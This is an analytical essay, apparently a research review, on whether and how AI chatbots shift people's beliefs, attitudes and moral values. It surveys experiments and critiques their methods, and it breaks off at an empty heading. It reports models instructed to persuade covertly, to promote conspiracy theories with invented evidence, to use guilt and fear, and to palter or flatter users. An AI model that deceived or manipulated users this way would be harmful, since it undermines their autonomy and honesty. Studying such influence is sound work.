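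Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, questions whether aspiration requires a special theory. He describes learning to love running. He hated it at first, but he liked being outdoors and having time to clear his mind. Running became easier, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as holding to his course despite the pain. He had enough ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and he gained more as he went. He also doubts that aspirants are unusually ignorant of their goals, since people rarely understand everything about what they are doing.

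Katsafanas's explanation seems simpler, and it fits many real changes of value. It also shows why good reasons at each step aren't enough. The recruit may have had a sensible reason to stay for dinner, then for the weekend, then to help with the harvest, and still ended up somewhere she would never have agreed to go.

### The value change problem

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann applies these questions to the design of AI systems. She argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how people's values develop. Designers therefore have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

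In one of Ammann's examples, a man finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he loves it. In another, a woman called Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that worships it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. They end up with the same taste, so any objection to Elsa's change must be to the process. Ammann thinks the main difference is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and can slow it, stop it or change its course. In a third case, which she considers unclear, a video site's recommendations gradually get someone obsessed with jazz. Nobody forces him to watch, but he didn't set out to change, and the company wants to keep him watching whether or not that is good for him.

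The student meets this standard well because she could argue back or drop the class. The patient meets it well if he can stop after any session, and less well if one session changes him permanently. The recruit may have chosen freely to come, but she has since lost contact with anyone who could help her reconsider. An outsider can check some of this without knowing what she truly values, for instance by finding out whether she has a phone and a way to leave. This is an advantage over tests that depend on her own verdict.

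Ammann thinks that preventing people's values from changing can wrong them by denying them a say in who they become. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which a simple measure crowds out the richer value it stands for. Students who judge their education by their grades may stop noticing whether they are curious, and so never learn that they cared about curiosity. An AI system could have this effect without trying to persuade anyone. If an assistant suggests hobbies that match its user's existing tastes, he may never come across one he would have had to learn to enjoy. An employer who reads applications herself may realize halfway through that she wants a different kind of colleague. If software ranked the applicants by her original criteria, she would not make that discovery.

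Self-determination is harder to interpret when people want to limit their own later choices. Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian who will one day inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her. If he later changes his mind, it is unclear whether the younger or the older man should decide. Letting him revoke the document would make his earlier decision pointless, but holding him to it would let one self rule another.

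He could go further and ask a hypnotist to make his ideals permanent. He would have chosen this freely but destroyed his ability to reconsider, so the two parts of Ammann's standard conflict. A person's own choices can also lead her to values she would now find horrible. For example, she could be offered a million dollars for each pill she takes that makes her slightly more willing to kill. Each pill would make the next one easier to accept, and nobody would force her to take any of them.

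Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point, and these cases show why it needs additions. One reasonable addition is to be more suspicious of changes that are harder to undo. That would count against the hypnotist and the pills, but also against having children, so it can only be a reason for caution.

### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

Few researchers could run tests like these on thousands of people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) instead compare the influence of AI systems with that of *deliberative polls*, a process many people already trust. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, organizers survey a random sample of citizens about some policies. The citizens then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups and question experts who disagree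 with one another, and the organizers survey them again. The researchers argue that if conversations with AI move opinions in similar directions, this is some initial evidence that the AI's influence is acceptable.

*DeliberationBench* used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which had 2,460 participants and covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. Then 4,088 other Americans rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of these participants discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers didn't ask the models to persuade anyone. According to the paper's supplement, the models' only standing instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or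 maker.

About 44 percent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots, though these figures include movement in either direction and ordinary variation in people's answers. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, and this relationship was statistically significant for both sets of proposals. There was no such relationship among people who had discussed travel. This suggests that the content of the policy conversations mattered, but not decisively, because the travel group was only a third as large and chance could more easily have hidden a relationship.

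The match was only partial. The deliberative polls on American politics had brought Democrats and Republicans an average of 0.31 points closer together, whereas the AI conversations left the gap about the same. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after people talked with an AI, although not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than political opponents in a discussion group would, but they didn't test this explanation.

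The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that one company's model is pushing users toward unusual views, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share.

Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because people can accept deliberation as a fair process without agreeing on which policies are right. But their experiment compares outcomes. It shows that the poll and the chatbot conversations moved average opinion in similar directions, which they could do for different reasons. Suppose support for nuclear power rises in both. People in the poll may have questioned engineers and critics about waste and decided the risk was acceptable, while the chatbot may have left out the waste or made up a reassuring statistic.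 The average ratings could look the same, but only the people in the poll would have changed their minds for reasons that could survive closer examination.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or a one-sided account. They therefore recommend also checking whether models lead people to believe true things and represent different viewpoints fairly. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and a model trained that way could presumably learn to produce the expected shifts by any method that worked. They also reject rewarding models for leaving opinions unchanged, since such a model might discourage users who want to reconsider their views. This concern is close to Ammann's second worry.

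A mismatch wouldn't prove that a model had done anything wrong, either. Deliberative polls have their own biases, because someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. Another random sample of people might also have changed their minds differently, and a chatbot might give a user accurate information that the people in the poll never heard. Whether or not the results match, they concern only people's attitudes to particular proposals.

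## What makes conversation with an AI persuasive

The chatbots in *DeliberationBench* shifted people's opinions without being told to persuade. Other researchers have told AI models to change people's minds and varied how fast the models wrote, how truthful they had to be, which tactics they used and what information they had about the listener.

### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their support for a position on British policy from 0 to 100, typically discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

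The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The AI moved attitudes about 14 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters moved them 6.0 points less than the AI, even though they had researched their issues in advance, practiced on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved them 5.9 points less than the AI.

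The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool for practicing against the AI that had beaten them, reviewing their own results and seeing what the AI would have said at key moments. In the same experiment, some participants talked with an AI that the researchers had limited to roughly the speed and message length of a human debater.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
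|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The coached debaters and the restricted AI were about equally persuasive, so the unrestricted AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write in the time available. The humans couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or a family doctor might do better.

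### How many claims fit into a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it put more information into each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

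Participants' ratings are consistent with this. When the researchers restricted the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell only about half as much. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes other experiments, in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality while it asked for donations. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but had no consistent effect on what they gave.

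The number of claims may not be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary it on its own. The restricted AI also replied later and seemed more human. It is also unclear why extra claims would help. Each might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its claims, which would hardly be rational persuasion even if every claim were true.

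These results seem to conflict with the research on deep canvassing, where exchanging stories worked better than arguments alone. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and someone typing to a stranger can't do everything a canvasser does on a doorstep.

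More information may also be less useful for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that talking with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. Telling the AI to focus on information about the issue made it better at changing attitudes, but not at changing what people did.

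For their own experiment on behavior, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what an individual donation achieves. Participants talked with the model or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

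### Whether the truth has an advantage

If people respond to the number of claims, a persuader might do just as well by making some of them up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was also almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

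In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the September 11 attacks were an inside job. An AI then argued for or against the theory. Participants started near the middle of a 100-point belief scale, so their belief could rise about as much as it could fall.

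The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version, with its safeguards in place, produced similar changes. The experiment had no control conversation, but the researchers cite earlier work in which discussing an unrelated subject with an AI had essentially no effect on such beliefs.

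The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. With the first model, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. It seems easier to convince someone that a dubious theory has some merit than to make them a firm believer.

In another experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a theory, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against one. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to set out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction.

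The chatbot could still do harm when it was accurate, because true statements can mislead. A chatbot can dwell on suspicious details and leave out their ordinary explanation, which is called *paltering*. In the quarter of conversations where GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, arguing for a theory still raised belief by about 5 points with the instruction and about 11 without it, so fact-checking each sentence would miss part of the problem. Pressure to persuade also leads to false statements. David Rand, one of Costello's co-authors, told Scientific American that a bot "has to start grasping at straws" when it runs out of accurate evidence.

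Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, participants who had been misled by the AI learned of the deception and talked with a second AI, which rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is reassuring, but the correction came immediately and from the researchers who had arranged the deception. A person misled by a chatbot at home would probably not be told.

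The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Whether the truth had an advantage therefore depended much more on how developers had built the model than on listeners' ability to spot falsehoods.

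Participants in this experiment were more careful about what they would share. Before and after the conversation, they also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for it, that proportion rose by at most 9 points with any model, which could have been chance. The researchers suggest that people may worry about their reputation if they spread something false. But nobody actually published anything, so these answers may overstate how careful people would be with a real post.

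### Manipulative tactics and their success

A chatbot can also appeal to guilt or fear. Akbulut and colleagues tested how much such tactics add to persuasion, in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. Some talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. The rest read cards that also favored one side.

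The researchers gave the model one of two sets of instructions. Under *explicit steering*, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under *non-explicit steering*, they gave it the same kind of hidden goal without mentioning such tactics, and told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. They then used another AI model to check the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including guilt, fear, false urgency and attacks on other people's character. Such cues appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering.

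Despite this difference, the two versions were about equally successful on policy. Both changed more people's beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to say they would sign a petition. On investments, the version with explicit steering was better at strengthening views people already leaned toward, but not at reversing them or getting people to stake bonus money. It had a clearer advantage on supplements, where it reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did.

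More manipulation rarely brought more success, possibly because both versions could give participants plenty of one-sided information. If information does most of the persuading, a guilt trip may add little. Some tactics may also have put people off. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's side in conversations where it had appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it had attacked other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. But these are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt on some people because they were already resisting. The researchers also examined many such relationships without correcting for the chance that some would appear by luck.

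A company that checks its chatbot only for manipulative phrases therefore learns little about how far the chatbot will move people. Testing only whether people change their minds is no better, because it doesn't distinguish someone who learned a relevant fact from someone who gave in to a threat. Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring both manipulative phrases and changes of mind, separately for each subject and country. Participants in India, for example, strengthened their beliefs about policies and supplements less often than participants elsewhere, but committed to action more often.

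### Arguing back

Persuasion also depends on what the listener does. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) summarizes experiments that he and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were talking with an AI and others with another participant, but an AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's original view.

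People who thought they were facing an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, Tomaino and Jung found that people consider AI hard to persuade, because they think it can't really hold an opinion or its position is fixed in advance. Arguing with it therefore seems pointless. But people who don't argue don't come up with objections, which makes them easier to persuade, according to Greenwald's theory.

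This might explain part of the result with the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants who their partner was, but a 300-word reply in under a second strongly suggests an AI. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants found it more humanlike, so perhaps they also argued with it more. Long, fast messages could discourage objections even when readers don't suspect an AI, because they have too much to answer.

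The effect may not extend to every subject. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which an AI's arguments also lowered belief in conspiracy theories when participants thought it was human. The evidence may matter more than who presents it when the question is factual, but a preference for morning exercise is based on little that anyone could check.

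Across the four experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants with greater trust in AI changed their beliefs more, whichever way the AI argued. Frequent AI users changed theirs less. Political views and age made no reliable difference. Perhaps frequent users have seen enough mistakes to be wary, though people who were already wary might also use AI differently.

### What the AI knows about the listener

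Many people fear that an AI with access to someone's personal data could find an argument that this particular person can't resist. Salvi and colleagues (2025), often cited in support of this fear, studied 900 people who debated either GPT-4 or another person. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with personal information about people had 81 percent higher odds of persuading them than humans without that information. But this compares an informed AI with uninformed humans, so some of the difference may come from the AI's other advantages.

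To measure the effect of personalization, researchers have to compare the same AI with and without it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three experiments in which tailoring answers to participants' political preferences appeared to be the chatbots' most effective strategy. The advantage disappeared in a fourth experiment, which added a group that received untailored answers. Personalization also had little effect in a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others with about 77,000 participants.

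A message tailored to a wrong guess about the listener can be less persuasive than a general one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the reader's own demographic group raised more money than general ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals written for a different group did worse than general ones in both experiments.

Personal information about a user can also make a chatbot easier to influence. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had people debate a chatbot that took the opposite side on a controversial topic, while a control group read a statement. The 266 participants barely changed their opinions, but the chatbot moved substantially toward theirs. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot had personal information about the participant. Developers train chatbots to satisfy users, so a chatbot may use this information to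 agree with someone instead of changing their mind.

The effect probably depends on what the AI knows about the person. From a woman's age and party, it can infer little about why she holds a particular view. It might infer more from her personality or values, and *Sensed but Not Told* cites research in which messages fitted to these did better than general ones. She may also state her reasons during the conversation. In Costello's experiments, for instance, participants described their theory in their own words, so the AI could address that version of it without a profile.

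Even that advantage of conversation isn't certain. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which AI got people to moderate their political views, but customized messages and discussion worked no better than a single basic argument. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for more systematic tests of both. If messages fitted to a person's values do work better, that would be another case of moral reframing and would leave those values unchanged.

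### Beliefs, attitudes and a pound coin

These researchers seldom asked about values. Nearly all measured beliefs, attitudes to policies or what people did with small sums of money. Some of the changes lasted. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in their policy experiments to rate the same positions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After so long, the remaining shift was probably sincere and not an effort to please the researchers. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence so far of comparable effects outside experiments.

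A change of values should spread to new cases, and one of Costello's results resembles this. Participants also changed their belief in conspiracy theories that the AI hadn't discussed, in the same direction as their belief in the one it had. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating. Even if it holds up, it may not show a change of values. Someone who now suspects more cover-ups has changed her beliefs about how governments behave, but she may care about honesty in government as much as before and be angrier only because she thinks there is less of it.

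The donations seem to be a better test of what people care about, because giving cost them something. But the AI had explained what a donation achieves, and a person who already wants to help children will give more if she learns that a small sum does more good than she thought. If the conversation had made her care more about children in need, we would expect her to give more the next time too. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

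## Whether a chatbot can shift moral judgments

Teng and colleagues had a chatbot argue with people about the morality of eight misdeeds, including that of the manager who promotes his relative. Their paper's title, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, makes a stronger claim than any of the experiments on policies or donations supports. Whether their own experiment supports it depends on how they chose which way the chatbot would argue.

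### Eight misdeeds and two chatbots

The researchers recruited 54 young people at the University of Hong Kong and excluded one whose data were incomplete. In each of eight rounds, participants read a one-sentence description of a misdeed and rated from 1 to 9 how immoral it was and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the misdeed again. Participants spoke aloud, and the chatbot, which ran on a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, answered in text. About two weeks later, 47 of the remaining 53 participants rated the misdeeds once more.

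In four of the rounds, the participant and the chatbot discussed the event. If she had rated it above 5, the chatbot was instructed to lower the rating, for instance by asking about the wrongdoer's motives or whether the harm could be undone. If she had rated it below 5, the chatbot was to raise the rating by emphasizing foreseeable harm or the duties of the wrongdoer's role. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It was told never to reveal its aim. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot discussed a harmless topic with her, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

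The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people who came back and had at least one event pushed each way.

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality, chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Immorality, chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Immorality, chat about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Punishment, chatbot argued for leniency | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
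| Punishment, chatbot argued for strictness | 3.23 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| Punishment, chat about something else | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.40 |

These shifts look very large in the reported effect sizes, partly because the researchers had sorted the events by whether the first rating was above or below 5, which kept the first ratings in each group close together. For strictness, the effect was about 1.6 standard deviations right after the conversation and more than 2 at the end, but the average rating never reached the middle of the scale. The paper's own tests showed no significant difference between the second and third ratings, although according to the abstract the effects grew over the two weeks.

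The results for punishment are weak. Ratings did not change significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency. When it argued for strictness, the rise was significant only after two weeks. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment. Both points are fair, but someone who had really come to care less about fairness would probably also want to punish the manager less.

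### Regression to the mean

The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and ratings far from the middle tend to move that way even without persuasion. A participant with no settled view of some events might rate each one 4 or 6 as if by coin toss, then do the same two weeks later. The events she first rated 6 would now average 5, a point lower, and those she first rated 4 would average a point higher, though she wouldn't have changed her mind. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, appears whenever ratings are partly random and researchers group them by their first value.

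Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, deliberately produced a false result this way. They used the photographs from Huang's conformity experiment and told 13 students that a group's average rating of each face would be on the screen but invisible to them. For three-quarters of the faces, the computer set the average above or below the student's own rating, within the limits of the scale. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings seemed to have moved toward the averages they had never seen. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen controlled for the first ratings.

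How much regression to expect depends on how consistently people judge the same thing twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six life-and-death dilemmas and then judge them again about a week later. The correlation was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and one in seven crossed to the other side of the scale. If the ratings are about equally spread out both times, the expected second rating is:

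average + correlation × (first rating − average)

Teng's returning participants gave an average initial rating of about 6. With a correlation of 0.66, an event first rated 7.5 should be rated about 7.0 (6 + 0.66 × 1.5) two weeks later, even without a chatbot. The actual figure was 6.97. For an event first rated 3.2, the same calculation gives about 4.2, compared with an actual 4.67. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes from other people judging other dilemmas, but it suggests that regression to the mean could explain all of the lasting shift toward leniency and more than half of the shift toward strictness.

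The control events in the table can't rule out regression to the mean, because they include both high and low first ratings, which would regress in opposite directions and cancel out. The paper's overall index of persuasion has the same flaw, because it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as success for events the chatbot argued about, but counts rises as positive and falls as negative for control events.

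Teng and colleagues address this in their supplement by comparing the events the chatbot argued about with control events first rated on the same side of 5. Right after the conversation, only the ratings of the discussed events had changed, in both directions. This is decent evidence of an immediate effect, although the result for leniency only just reached statistical significance. Ratings had regressed little by then, probably because participants remembered the ones they had given five minutes earlier.

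Over the next two weeks, though, ratings of the high-rated control events fell too, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the two sets of ratings may have ended up at the same level, with one falling at once and the other later. Checking this would require comparing the first and last ratings in both sets, and the supplement doesn't include that comparison.

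Even the immediate effect may not be due to the chatbot's arguments. Participants spent five minutes thinking about some of the events, but in the rounds for the other events they spent that time thinking about pets. Considering an event at length might by itself make an extreme rating more moderate.

### From eight verdicts to moral values

The researchers picked the events from a pool of 80 because their ratings for immorality and confidence were closest to the average. This left room for ratings to move in either direction, but it also meant that people in an earlier test had no strong view on these cases. Confidence in judging the manager averaged only 3.9 out of 9, so a small shift in that judgment is very different from a change in something a person cares deeply about.

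Two weeks later, participants rated only the same eight events again. Yet three of the eight involve favoritism: the manager, a judge who takes a case although the defendant is his friend, and a player who passes the ball only to his friends. If a conversation about the manager had made someone care less about fairness, her view of the judge should have softened too, even if she had talked about cats in the round about the judge. Teng and colleagues don't report this comparison, though their data might allow a rough version of it.

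The paper also concludes that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the two chatbots as about equally likable and convincing. That doesn't follow, since a customer can find a salesman charming and still know what he is doing. Nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds, which would have been easy to do at the end.

The paper also suggests that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, since conformity to a group fades within days. But the evidence for that fading comes from ratings of strangers' faces, not moral judgments, and Teng's experiment had no human persuader for comparison.

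### Chatbots that argue from rules or from outcomes

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of regression by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbots. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other reasoned from outcomes. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with their assigned chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

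Each dilemma describes a harmful act. In ten, the harm achieves a greater good, and in the other ten the benefit is smaller. Someone who rejects the harm in both kinds scores high on rule-based morality, while someone who accepts it only when the benefit is large scores high on outcome-based morality.

Each chatbot raised participants' scores for the kind of moral reasoning it used. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based morality and 0.98 in outcome-based morality. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean should affect both groups alike, so this is better evidence than Teng's that a chatbot's moral influence can last for two weeks. Lyu and colleagues infer that participants had internalized the arguments. They may have, but the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants may have remembered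 what they had concluded about each.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested for effects on new topics. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss, including legal abortion, compulsory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable effect on these ratings through participants' moral scores. The rule-based one seemed to make people more reluctant to adopt almost any new policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are.

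This is the closest that experiments with persuasive chatbots have come to changing a general principle, but the evidence that the change spread to people's views of the policies is indirect. It combines two findings, that the chatbot raised rule-based scores and that people with higher scores liked the policies less. Combining them can give a statistically significant result even when the groups' average policy ratings are the same. People with high scores may also have disliked the policies for other reasons, such as their religion.

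### Advice without reasons

A chatbot's advice can shift moral judgments even when it gives no argument. In a 2023 experiment with 1,269 people, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether advice works better with an argument than without one. They asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants first read an answer from ChatGPT to a similar question. When the answer argued for sacrificing one person, 70 percent said that pushing the stranger was right, compared with 27 percent when it argued against. When participants saw only the recommendation, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. Answers attributed to an unnamed moral adviser had about the same effect.

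Krügel and colleagues think people facing a painful choice welcome any way out. Few seem to realize how much the advice matters. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 80 percent of participants denied that the advice had influenced them, according to SciTechDaily.

Chatbot advice can also shift people's judgments about dilemmas more ordinary than whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked participants, for example, whether a man who has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 should sell it online for $300 instead. In one experiment, some participants had just watched the same chatbot give ridiculous advice, such as telling a person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Its later advice about the dilemma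 moved these participants as much as it moved those who had seen it give sensible advice. In another experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

These results seem to conflict with Hackenburg's finding that AI persuades by making many factual claims. One explanation is that a policy debate involves many facts the listener doesn't know, whereas anyone who reads about the laptop already has the facts that matter. *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, a 2025 experiment, fits this explanation. It compared 101 people's views before and after they talked with a chatbot. They became less convinced that eating meat is necessary and natural, which are partly factual matters, but no less convinced that it is normal and nice.

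Other experiments found that people follow an artificial adviser about as readily as a human one. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against common moral norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did. In *Robots in the moral loop*, military cadets' median response moved from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, whether a robot or a person advised them to minimize deaths.

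Someone who changes a moral judgment because of a recommendation given without reasons has learned nothing she could apply to the next case. She may be complying, or adopting someone else's answer to a question she finds hard. Either would explain a large shift in her judgment without any change in her values.

### A values questionnaire after a conversation

A chatbot may also affect how people treat others even when it doesn't argue for anything. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got flattering advice about a conflict were less willing to repair it. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may have kept users' attention on themselves.

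Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that each set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a man wonders whether to take a better job in another city although his partner likes where they live. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person facing it and then filled in a different third of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. For the second dilemma only, three-quarters of them talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

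Right after the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal interests than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the difference came from power and achievement. Neighboring values on Schwartz's circle moved together, as expected if priorities had really shifted, and all three chatbots had much the same effect. By the third dilemma, a few minutes later, the difference was close to zero.

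People who talked with a chatbot appeared more ambitious on the second questionnaire. Based on later results, Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversations affected which values were active at that moment, while the values people hold change over years. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time with the dilemma, rather than the chatbots, may have caused the effect.

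### An experiment that could detect a change of values

Combining Rahman's questionnaires with Lyu's random assignment would give a much better test of the claim in Teng's title. For example, suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can make people put family before fairness. Some weeks before the chatbot conversations, participants would fill in part of Schwartz's questionnaire and judge several cases of favoritism. The researchers would then randomly assign them to a chatbot that argued for loyalty, one that argued for fairness, or one that discussed the same cases without taking a side.

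Afterwards, participants would judge cases that no chatbot had mentioned, including some that don't involve family loyalty, such as the examiner who takes money from a stranger. They would answer again after one month and six months, preferably in what looked like an unrelated survey. They would also divide real money between a relative and a stranger who had done better work. Finally, the researchers would explain what the chatbot had been trying to do and ask participants whether they wanted to keep their new priorities.

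Rahman and colleagues had 50 people in each group, which is enough to detect a medium-sized difference right after a conversation. An effect that lasted six months would probably be much smaller, so each group would need several hundred people to detect it.

The experiment would be hard to justify if it worked, because some participants would leave with values that the researchers had chosen for them. Researchers could instead recruit people who already want to change, such as a man who wishes he cared less about promotion and more about his children. That would be easier to defend, but it would not show whether a chatbot can change the values of people who are happy with theirs.

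## What happens when people use AI for weeks and months

Teng's participants talked with a persuasive chatbot for five minutes at a time, and in most other experiments on AI persuasion, researchers paid people to have one conversation. Someone who uses an assistant every day may come to trust it, and it has many more chances to influence her. But she also decides what to talk about, and she may never mention the subject somebody hopes to change her mind about.

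### Eight weeks of covert argument

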